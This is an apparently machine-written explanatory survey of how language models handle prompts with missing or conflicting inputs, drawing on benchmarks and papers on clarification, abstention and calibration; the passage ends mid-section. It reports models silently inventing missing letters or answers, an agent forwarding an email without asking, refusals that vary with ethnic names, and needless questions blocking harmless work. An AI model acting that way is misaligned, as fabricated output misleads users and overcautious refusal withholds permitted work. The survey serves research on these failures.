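# How chat models respond when a prompt leaves out a required input or contains conflicting ones

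## Required inputs, and the ways a model can respond when they are wrong

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer whatever text they receive, and in commercial use a program often writes most of that text. The program uses a *prompt template*, which is fixed wording with fields that the program fills in before each call to the model. For example, a hospital might use the template "Summarise {document} for {audience}". Every night, a program fills in a discharge letter as the document and "ward nurses" as the audience, sends the result to a model, and files the summary in the patient's record. Such software is called a *prompt pipeline*, and usually nobody reads the prompts or responses while it runs.

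If the database returns no letter, the model receives the instruction "Summarise for ward nurses" with nothing to summarise. If the program joins two records by mistake, the audience field may contain both "patients aged ten" and "consultant cardiologists", and no single summary suits both. The model will usually return something in either case. It may invent a patient when the letter is missing, or write only for the cardiologists when the audiences conflict. In both cases it may also ask a question that nobody will see, or decline.

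When a user asks for a summary of a letter, the letter is a *required input* because the task has no determinate answer without it. A length preference is not required, since a summary of any reasonable length would still summarise the right letter.

### Messages, models and harnesses

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, describes a conversation with a chat model as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI writes the system messages, the company that builds an application writes the developer messages, and the user messages carry either what a person typed or data the application supplies. Many people outside OpenAI use "system message" more loosely, for the developer's standing instructions. In the hospital's case, those instructions might be rules about tone and privacy, with the filled template following as a user message.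 OpenAI adds that a model accessed through a programming interface cannot know whether there is an end user apart from the developer.

A *completion model* continues whatever text it is given, with no chat format. Given half a form, it writes the other half. A *chat model* is a language model trained further on conversations to write the assistant's part, which is one reason it may respond to a missing input with a question instead of continuing the text. A *reasoning model* is a chat model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI hides that chain from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, so they may not see a doubt that appears there but not in the answer.

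An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a file search or an email program. The software around it is the *harness*. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent tasks with information removed or blurred, describes the harness as the part that assembles the model's context and manages the loop of tool calls. An input can therefore go missing in the harness even when the program filled every field.

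### Missing, ambiguous and conflicting inputs

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) use the example "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" They write this as y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, which can't be solved without x₀, the number of eggs she started with. They distinguish a *missing input* like this from ambiguity by the stage at which the difficulty arises. A solver first turns the words into a problem and then solves it. An ambiguous request can be turned into several problems, each with an answer, while a request with a missing input gives one clear problem that can't be solved until the input is supplied.

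The hospital's template can fail in both ways. If the audience field holds "residents", the word may mean junior doctors or people who live in a care home, and a competent writer could write for either group. If the document field is blank, the task is clear, but no one can do it without the document.

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a formal test of whether the available information determines an answer. The information is sufficient if every situation that fits it yields the same answer, and incomplete otherwise. For example, a Twenty Questions player who knows only that the animal can swim cannot tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin. Similarly, a prompt with a blank document field fits every possible discharge letter.

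The test assumes that at least one situation fits. That assumption fails when a prompt contains *conflicting inputs*, which are two or more instructions or values that no output can satisfy together, like the ten-year-olds and the cardiologists. A missing input instead leaves too many answers open.

*Underspecification* is the wider term. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define it as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Their example is a trip adviser whose prompt covers tone and bookings but not whether to remind travellers about visas. Nearly every prompt is underspecified in this sense, often harmlessly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" where the user or developer has stated no preference. A default can supply a sensible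 length for a summary, but it can't supply the contents of a missing discharge letter.

Missing information is also harder to notice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues write that ambiguity "tends to declare itself" because the competing readings are in the request, whereas underspecification "leaves no such trace" because users rarely know what the model lacks, and the model can assign a likely value and answer with confidence. This is less true of templates than of conversation, since a blank field often leaves a visible sign, such as a heading with nothing under it. The omission is harder to spot when a scanner drops the second page of a letter, because the remaining text may read like a complete letter.

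Models can also fail to react when the prompt visibly signals a problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, includes five cases that use a verb with two practical meanings, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a message or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. In another case, the instruction broke off ungrammatically where a detail was missing, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart record without asking. Models may have less trouble recognising such problems than acting on them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether a question was ambiguous with their answers to it, and found that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

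### The possible responses

| Response | Document field blank | Two incompatible audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Silent filling | A fluent summary of a letter that does not exist | A summary for "general readers", whom neither entry names |
| Stating an assumption and going on | A summary of a typical letter, under a note that no letter arrived | A summary for cardiologists, under a note that the model chose them |
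| Clarification request | A request for the letter | A question about which audience the hospital wants |
| Missing-input refusal | A statement that without a letter there can be no summary | A statement that the audience is unsettled, and no summary |
| Stall | A run that waits for a letter nobody will send | A chain of thought that weighs the two audiences until its allowance of text runs out |
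| Silently choosing one side | Does not arise | A summary for cardiologists, with no mention of the children |

*Silent filling* means guessing a missing input without saying so. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents on ambiguous instructions, calls its version "silent failure" and reports it as the most common failure when the agent has a single turn. For instance, an agent told to "clean up" data assumes this means deleting every row with a missing value. Silently choosing one side of a conflict is the same fault with fewer options to choose from. It can be harder to catch because the output matches something in the prompt. A nurse who opens the cardiologists' summary, for example, sees a correct summary of the right letter.

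Researchers disagree about whether a model should state an assumption and answer on that basis. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the agent has invented a constraint to avoid asking. OpenAI recommends much the same approach for a question about colleges in Rochester, with the model answering for Rochester, New York, and offering to switch if the user meant another Rochester. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, accepts either a clarifying question or an answer that covers several perspectives, and marks down a single answer without a disclaimer. Under its rules, a single answer with a disclaimer falls somewhere between the two. Guessing rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

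A *missing-input refusal* declines a task because information is lacking, not because the request is harmful. It can overlap with a clarification request, because a model can say it is unable to answer and ask for what it needs in the same reply. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI wants the model to say that it cannot read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI counts both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen as violations. *ClarEval* treats the question "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it doesn't tell the user which details to give.

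A *stall* is a run that yields no usable output because the model waits for a reply or uses up its budget on reasoning. Whether a response counts as a stall depends on the setting as much as on the text. "Which audience do you want?" is a clarification request when a doctor reads it, but a stall when a program expects a summary. Worse, the program may file the question in the patient's record as the summary. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that reasoning models may also waste thousands of tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models read and write, on a wrong interpretation.

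The same paper considers answering every reading at once, which saves a round of questions. The hospital would get two summaries, one for each audience. This works only if the next step can accept both. In database queries, the readings may need different table structures, and there may be no natural way to combine them. Answering every reading doesn't help with a blank document, which has unlimited possible readings.

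The kind of response a prompt gets is often *brittle*, meaning that a small change in the inputs changes it, in ways that vary with wording, model or run. A model might ask for the missing letter when the gap falls mid-sentence, but invent one when the gap follows the heading "Document". Yang and colleagues measured something similar with 60 requirements across three tasks, using GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all since superseded. The models often met requirements that the prompt omitted, but not consistently enough for a developer to rely on. In 41.1% of cases, they met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. However, their success on omitted requirements varied more from one prompt to another, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, over twice the figure for stated requirements. After the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation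 was 7.9 points for omitted requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

Averages also hide variation between runs. Huang, Li and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds in one run out of three on every task has the same mean score as one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks. The hospital could plan around the second system by not giving it the letters it gets wrong.

### When to ask and when to guess

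The right response depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and on whether anyone can reply. Asking a question is therefore not always the best response, nor is guessing silently always the worst, and a run without a summary is not always a failure. Huang, Li and colleagues score completion separately from compliance partly because an agent that waits for a necessary clarification may be acting properly while the task stays undone. *AgentAbstain* records a case in which a needless question blocked a harmless action.

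If a guess has probability p of being wrong and a wrong guess causes a loss of L, the expected loss from guessing is p × L. If a question gets a reply with probability r, the exchange causes a loss of c, and a run that stops with no reply causes a loss of S, the expected loss from asking is r × c + (1 − r) × S, provided the reply settles the matter. The model should ask when the expected loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss from guessing.

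Some hypothetical staff times illustrate how the answer changes. Answering a question from the model takes 1 minute. A stopped run takes 10, because someone has to find it in the morning and restart it. Redoing a summary written for the wrong audience takes 6 minutes, and tracing and undoing an invented letter in a patient's record takes 60.

| Input | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking, with a reply | Cost of asking, with no reply | Cheapest course |
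|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Residents", 90% likely to mean junior doctors | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 1 | 10 | Guess in both settings |
| Two incompatible audiences, equally likely | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 | 10 | Ask if someone will reply, otherwise guess |
| Blank document | 1 × 60 = 60 | 1 | 10 | Ask if someone will reply, otherwise stop |

In the two-audience case, asking is the better choice only if the chance of a reply exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. In the blank-document case, asking is better whatever the chance of a reply. Even if that chance is zero, stopping overnight with no summary is the least bad option.

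Stating an assumption changes L but not p. A doctor who reads "written for junior doctors" at the top of the page can see within seconds that the model guessed the wrong audience. In a pipeline with no reader, the note doesn't help unless the model puts it where it does no harm. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks for a translation of Python code into JavaScript and wants only valid code back. The recommended answer includes the guess about the runtime environment as a code comment, which the machine ignores and a later programmer can read.

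This comparison is old in decision theory, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a procedure for agents. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the answers to a candidate question, and calculates how much an answer would improve its final action on average. It asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule. The usual alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold, which ignores the stakes. In one test by Dong and colleagues, a correct guess at an animal is worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. An agent that is 80% confident stands to lose 0.2 points on the animal and 2 on the diagnosis, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.5 points, asking could be worthwhile only for the diagnosis.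 With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, their method scored 14.14 on this mixed task, against 11.49 for the best threshold. However, the method relies on the model's own probabilities, so if the model never considers that the letter might be missing, the calculation assigns no value to asking for it.

People also weigh uncertainty and the seriousness of a possible mistake when deciding whether to ask, though not in strict proportion. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked about 120 people how they would respond to instructions such as fetching a pot from one of several closed cabinets, or breaking down one of several doors with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty raised the rating of a clarifying question by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and adding a third cabinet didn't raise it further. More serious mistakes also made questions more likely, but the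 estimated effect was only about 4.5 points. In a companion experiment, people played a bartender serving a customer whose tastes they didn't know. They tended to recite the whole drinks list if it was short and to ask a question if it was long.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets rules for its own models, encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings. When a program will use the output, the model should go ahead despite "some ambiguity". If the model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so explicitly and decline if there is no way to proceed, which covers the case of the blank document. These rules are a target that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision in August 2026 that, among other things, clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises.

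Which of the two audiences the model should use is less clear. If the developer's message named one and the user's message named the other, the developer's would take precedence. But both are in the same field of one message, and the October 2025 text gives differing guidance for that case. One passage gives precedence to the later instruction, another mentions only later *messages*, and a third treats contradictory details as a possible mistake that the model should check before any consequential step.

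The model also has to work out whether it is in an interactive setting. OpenAI tells it to assume so unless the developer signals otherwise, by specifying a structured output format or by adding words such as "just the code". The hospital's template contains no such signal, so a model that followed the rules exactly would treat the nightly job as a chat and could properly ask about the blank field.

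## Completion models compared with chat models

A completion model continues the prompt rather than replying to it, so it can't ask about a blank field. It is trained to predict the next token in text that comes largely from the internet. To generate text, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, adds one token, and repeats. This process is the same when an input is missing. If the heading "Document" has nothing under it, the model writes something that could plausibly follow.

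The continuation depends on how the template ends. If the hospital's prompt had a blank document field and ended with "Summary for ward nurses:", the most likely continuation would be a summary. With no letter to constrain it, the summary would contain a typical patient's details. If the prompt were only the instruction "Summarise for ward nurses", the continuation might be another instruction, because instructions often come in lists.

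*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of the second kind from GPT-3, an OpenAI completion model. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When a prompt asked what a list in some code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time.

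Another of their prompts was "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 began with its own question, about what one can learn from socks, and then answered it. A question in a completion model's output is part of the document, and the model may go on to write the reply, so the question isn't a request for clarification.

### The default answer to a blank

When a template ends in a field for a label, the model invents only a single word, which makes the invention easy to measure. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured it in GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2. One prompt contained two film reviews with labels, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), followed by a third review without one. The researchers compared the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one. They then replaced the third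 review with "N/A". Because "N/A" contains no information about a film, an unbiased classifier would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

"Calibrate Before Use" traced such defaults to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common in the training text. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by one negative, the smallest GPT-3 model tested labelled nearly 90% of reviews Negative. In a test with 14 topics of equal size, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The same biases affect fields that take a fact instead of a label. GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one.

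Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the default and divides it out. Let **p** be the list of label probabilities for a real input, and **p**_cf the list for a content-free input such as "N/A". The corrected probabilities are

**q** = softmax(**Wp** + **b**), with **W** = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0.

The matrix **W** divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input. Softmax converts these ratios to probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier picks the label with the largest ratio. The second row below uses invented figures for a real review.

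| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" in the review field | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| A real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.97 | 1.05 |

Before the correction, the classifier labels this review Positive. Afterwards it labels it Negative, because the review made Positive less likely than "N/A" did.

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three content-free inputs, including "N/A" and an empty string. With no examples in the prompt, this calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%, but accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another stayed at 57.8%. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, the gain depended on the content-free input. Accuracy rose from 66.5% without calibration to 72.9% with an empty string, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random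 letters. An empty field and "N/A" are therefore different inputs to the model, although to a person both mean that there is no review.

Calibration makes the labels of real reviews more accurate, but it doesn't help when the review is missing. After the correction, the two labels tie on the content-free input, and the program still has to choose one because neither means "no review supplied". A developer can also run the template once with a blank field to see which label missing reviews will tend to get.

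### What assistant training added

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores to train InstructGPT further. On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is the paper's closest result to the blank letter case, but it covers information added to any input and does not separate out prompts with a missing input.

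During training, contractors were instructed to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping removed some prompts from which the model could have learned to ask for clarification. Some unclear prompts remained, and 5.1% of the prompts with written responses and 7.9% of those with rankings were labeled ambiguous.

The instructions for the final evaluation were more explicit. Under them, asking for clarification counted as helpful when an instruction was too confusing, and models were not supposed to invent context. For example, a polite reply to an email should not say that the writer can't come but is free next weekend if nobody supplied that information. However, these rules were for scoring finished models. During training, the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness, which may have favoured a fluent guess over an admission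 that something was missing.

InstructGPT's mistakes suggest that it learned to express doubt before it learned when doubt was appropriate. It accepted the false premise that eating socks after meditating is important, and reported that some experts believe the practice helps the brain leave its altered state. Yet when a prompt asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few false premises, and that the contractors had rewarded hedging because their instructions told them to value humility. They also noticed that performance fell when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, even compatible ones, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. All of these observations came from informal use and don't show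 how often the mistakes occurred.

When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure of the answer, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

Training data can also teach a model that a blank field is normal. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) introduced a small instruction-following model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, each with an instruction, an optional input and an answer written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Only about 40% of the examples had an input, and for the rest the template left out the input heading. The web demo also used this shorter form, according to the project's documentation, *stanford alpaca*. A blank input therefore meant that the task needed none, and the format had no way to mark a required input as missing.

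Some Alpaca examples went further and taught the model to fill in missing input without saying so. The documentation for *alpaca cleaned*, a corrected version of the data, describes an example that asked for a 200-word summary of "the given article" but supplied only a web address. The original answer was a full summary of an article about protests in Belarus. Text-davinci-003 had generated the whole example, including the address. The example therefore taught Alpaca to summarise an article it had not received. The corrected version treats this as a fault, along with entries that referred to missing code.

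Public training data also contains examples of the opposite response. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted 8,650 refusals from public datasets into 16 categories. They separated refusals where the model *should not* comply, on grounds such as law or privacy, from those where it *cannot*. The second group includes missing-input refusals, which they call "Missing Context". This category covers clear instructions that lack the information needed to carry them out. Their example is a request to fix an error in a program, sent without the program.

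Human annotators treated Missing Context as a fairly distinct category. When most of them chose it for a refusal, they seldom added other labels. Automatic classifiers confused it more often with gaps in a model's knowledge. The boundary can be hard to draw even in principle. For example, a product's serial number might have appeared in the training data, in which case the model lacks knowledge, or the user might have needed to supply it.

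The collection can't show how common such refusals are in training data, because the researchers searched for text similar to refusals they already had. They judged an unbiased census too laborious. Over half of their examples came from one large set of conversations with chat models, and only 120 came from Alpaca. They report that some public datasets filter out refusals to produce models that do not refuse. A filter based on wording would probably delete replies like "you haven't attached the code" along with refusals on safety grounds, removing the examples a pipeline most needs. Developers can instead add such examples deliberately, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 on requests with content removed.

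### Sentences with a blank

The most direct comparison of completion and chat models on a visible gap is in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, a study of social bias. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama models unfinished sentences about people with names typical of different ethnic groups. Three sizes of Llama 2-Chat received sentences such as "Mohammed got into the plane to [BLANK]", with a system message telling them to complete the blank. Llama 1, an older completion model, received the sentences without the marker or the system message. The researchers ran 1,792 prompts three times on each model and labelled all 21,504 outputs by hand.

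| Model | Answered | Answered in part or asked for more information | Failed, for example by repeating the blank | Refused | Refused with a harmful implication | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (7B) | 91% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 2-Chat (7B) | 74% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat (13B) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat (70B) | 55% | 1% | 0% | 35% | 9% | 0% |

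Llama 1 never refused. Given the prompt "Ama works as", it described Ama as a 3D artist with a degree from a London university and projects for the Olympic Games and the football World Cup.

The chat models' responses were more varied. Given a sentence about Zoyla's part in a film, the 70B model (70 billion parameters) responded that the prompt did not give enough information and requested details of the film and the role. In the 7B model's response, Esther always wins because she has a natural talent for "[BLANK]", and in the 13B model's response, Isabella "is eating a [BLANK]". These are single examples, so they do not establish how behavior varies with model size. The category that includes requests for information was rarest in the largest model, at 1%, and repetition of the blank was uncommon at every size. Refusals were clearly more common in the largest model.

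Many of those refusals had little to do with missing information. The 7B model refused 22% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names, although the sentences were otherwise the same. For the 70B model, the figures were 40% and 26%. This brittleness is troubling because the value in one field changed the model's response to a gap in another. The refusal labels also combine different reasons for refusing. In one case, the 13B model gave the missing name of Hang's husband as its reason, but the researchers counted this missing-input refusal together with safety refusals.

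In another response, the 7B model congratulated William on his marriage but wrote "[insert name here]" where his wife's name belonged. A person would notice this, but a program might send William the message with the placeholder still in it.

Inventing an answer was also less of a fault here than it would be in the hospital, because the chat models were instructed in the system message to complete the blank, and any sensible ending did that.

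### Moving prompts from completion to chat models

Completion models ordinarily take unfinished text as input, and developers relied on this to resume an output that had stopped partway. A chat model may treat the fragment as a finished message and start a new reply. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Restarting partially completed chat completion API calls*, one developer reported that the 0613 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continued a passage about penguins, whereas the later 0125 versions started over at one point. The developer blamed the chat format, which interrupts the text by wrapping each message in markers and adding an unseen cue for the assistant to speak. The best workaround the developer found was a user message reading "[continue AI completion]".

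This is one person's experience with one passage, and it involves a change between chat models as well as the step from completion to chat. Still, a pipeline that joins the old fragment to the new output would produce a document with two beginnings.

The effect of format has been better tested in chess. Willison (2024), *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then OpenAI's last completion model, played well, while most newer chat models played terribly. A list of moves is a natural text to continue, and recasting it as a conversation made the play much worse. Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well by adding three worked examples and having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next. The prompts were complete in both formats, so worse output after switching from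 a completion model to a chat model doesn't necessarily mean that a field is missing.

### When the user's turn is left open

Chat models are still continuing a text. The text is now a transcript with marked turns, and a chat model normally starts writing where the assistant's turn begins. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, moved the starting point. They represent an ordinary prompt as

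x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post,

where q is the user's request, T_pre is the marker that opens the user's turn, T_post closes that turn and opens the assistant's, and ⊕ means joining the pieces end to end. They gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct only T_pre. The model wrote a user's request, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest. Sending that request back in the normal way produced an answer. By repeating the two steps, they generated 4 million requests with answers, and in one of the resulting datasets more than half of the requests sought information.

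The invented requests match the rest of the transcript. A system message describing a mathematics assistant led the model to write mathematics questions, and a system message in Chinese led to a question in Chinese. In longer conversations, the model sometimes stopped writing as the user, especially the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers added a system message to keep it in that role.

The model invents the task itself, which looks like the most complete kind of silent filling, but an open turn differs from a blank message. When a pipeline sends an empty user message through a chat interface, the software normally supplies both T_pre and T_post, so the model receives an empty user turn and then writes the assistant's reply. *Magpie* doesn't test that case. Its results apply directly only to software that builds the raw transcript itself and stops too early, for instance because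 a bug drops the closing marker. The software might then record the invented user's question as the model's answer.

### Comparing a base model with its chat version

The studies so far do not establish how much of the difference comes from chat training, because Llama 1 and Llama 2-Chat belong to different generations and received different prompts. A cleaner test would compare a *base model* (a model before chat training) with its own chat version on the same templates, with and without the document. The chat version would also need to receive each prompt both as plain text and in its chat format, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format's markers.

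*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared base and chat models on recalling facts, not on handling missing or conflicting inputs. Within one model family, the base model scored 0.116 higher than the chat version and did better on every type of fact, even after the researchers gave the chat version a detailed prompt, worked examples and follow-up yes-or-no questions. Since chat training can change the output this much when nothing is missing, a test of blank fields needs complete prompts as a control. The paper also mentions a model that consistently named a city for someone still alive, presumably as the place of death. Repeating the question would not expose that error, because the model gives the same answer each time.

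It is difficult to choose a prompt that is fair to both the base and chat versions of a model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and chat models the same text to continue, so that differences in wording could not explain the results. The researchers recognised that this might put the chat models at a disadvantage, because those models had been trained to respond to questions and instructions. They ran a follow-up on 21 chat models, using each model's own chat format.

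In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models describe abstract concepts, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable when the prompt contained only one worked example. The researchers raised the number to three, but the added examples influenced the answers. When both emphasised one kind of description, the base models shifted towards it by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the chat versions by about 3 to 4.

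The same problem would affect a test with blank documents. If every worked example paired a discharge letter with a summary, the base model would have a strong pattern to continue when the next letter was missing. If one example had a blank letter and the answer "No letter supplied", the base model might copy that answer, and the test would then measure imitation of the example.

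## Experiments that remove information from a text prompt

Researchers usually study missing inputs by taking a complete task, deleting a fact that the answer depends on, and checking whether the model notices. Because they know what they deleted, they can tell whether the model's questions are useful or needless, and they can use the complete version to check whether the model could have done the task. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires that the complete question have exactly one answer and that the altered question have either no answer or several.

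For *AbstentionBench*, researchers at Meta selected 17 existing datasets that contain unanswerable questions and made three more by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (here, its mathematics exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In a typical question, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, so the overall score does not measure only how models handle missing inputs.

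The main measure is recall, the proportion of unanswerable questions on which a model declines to give a definite answer. A small Llama model judges the responses, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Among models such as GPT-4o and o1, recall ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details withheld, to almost perfect on a set of questions with no known answer. Llama 3.1 did barely better with 405 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

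The Meta team also tracked Tülu 3 through training, using the copies its developers released after each stage. Training improved recall on most kinds of question but reduced it on questions with missing context, where it fell sharply when the model learned to imitate example responses. The team suspects that few of those examples lacked context. OpenAI's contractors had similarly skipped very unclear prompts when they wrote examples for InstructGPT.

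### Long reasoning about a missing premise

Fan and colleagues made four sets of questions. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), and paired 300 elementary word problems with questions from other problems. They also deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and one premise from each of 58 competition problems. They used GPT-4o to judge from the end of each response whether the model had answered or had pointed out that information was missing. The table gives results for some of the models on GSM8K.

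| Model | Reasoning model? | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number deleted | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Most reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when the number was missing, while the other models wrote about as many as before or fewer. The extra text rarely helped, although o1 pointed out that information was missing more often than any non-reasoning model tested. On the competition problems, where the omission is harder to see, the best model pointed it out 38.5% of the time.

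In one altered problem, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the model has to find the original price without being told the discount. GPT-4o wrote down how a discount would relate the two prices, explained that it couldn't find the original price without one, and asked for the discount. DeepSeek-R1 also noted early on that the price was impossible to determine without a discount, but it kept trying to find an answer. It considered a standard discount for old bestsellers, a sales tax, a trick question, and an earlier question in the same series that might have stated the rate, and it reread the problem after each idea. After more than 30 paragraphs, it settled on a 25% discount and answered 19.50 / 0.75 = $26. The final answer described the 25% as an assumption, but a program that extracted only the price would lose that warning.

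This loop was typical. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to GSM8K problems, the word "alternatively" appeared 1.7 times on average when the problem was complete and 16.9 times when it lacked a number. Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each paragraph of the chains of thought for doubts about missing information. It found one in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the altered problems, on average in the second paragraph. The researchers repeated each judgement three times because the results were unstable, and a passing doubt doesn't show that the model had concluded that information was missing. Still, only 16.5% of final answers pointed out the gap, and the difference is too large for a failure to notice to explain most of the wrong answers.

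Newer reasoning models still fail to act when they notice that information is missing, but in at least one of them, missing information lengthens responses less than it did in earlier models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on maths, history, science and medical questions. The model averaged 2,839 tokens on questions with missing information and 2,659 on complete ones. It recognised the gap in its chain of thought in 52.9% of cases but abstained from answering in only 21.1%.

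The smaller Qwen3 models still write at length. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that costs twenty cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but left out the earlier rate. On unanswerable questions in general, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,500 to 4,600 tokens and declined to answer less than half the time. Even when Qwen3-4B explicitly identified the missing information, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time. These are all fairly small open models from 2025, so the results don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 loop in the same way.

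Training probably explains much of this behaviour. Fan and colleagues compared models from different developers, but *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the same models before reasoning training. After that training, recall (the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer) was 24% lower on average. Giving one of the reasoning models, s1.1, more tokens to reason with made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining to answer the others.

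Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, tested the training explanation directly. They scored responses to 274 problems with a missing or altered premise, giving the most credit for asking about the gap, less for a formula that keeps the missing quantity as a variable, such as 19.50 / (1 − d) for Kyle's book, and less still for declining to answer. When they trained a version of Qwen3-8B on complete problems and rewarded correct answers, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score on the incomplete problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the rewards favoured asking, the score on incomplete problems reached 51.7, and GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%. Some of that gain was expected because the reward and the test used the same categories of response. That overlap does not explain the fall to 8.7, which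 suggests that rewarding answers to solvable problems teaches a model to answer unsolvable ones too.

### Documents that answer only part of a question

Many templates have a slot for reference material, which may cover only part of what the user asks. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote five questions with three parts each and supplied material for one, two or all three parts, which gave 30 cases. In one question, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the UK health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One version of the material states that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but does not state what that entitlement is. A model can easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

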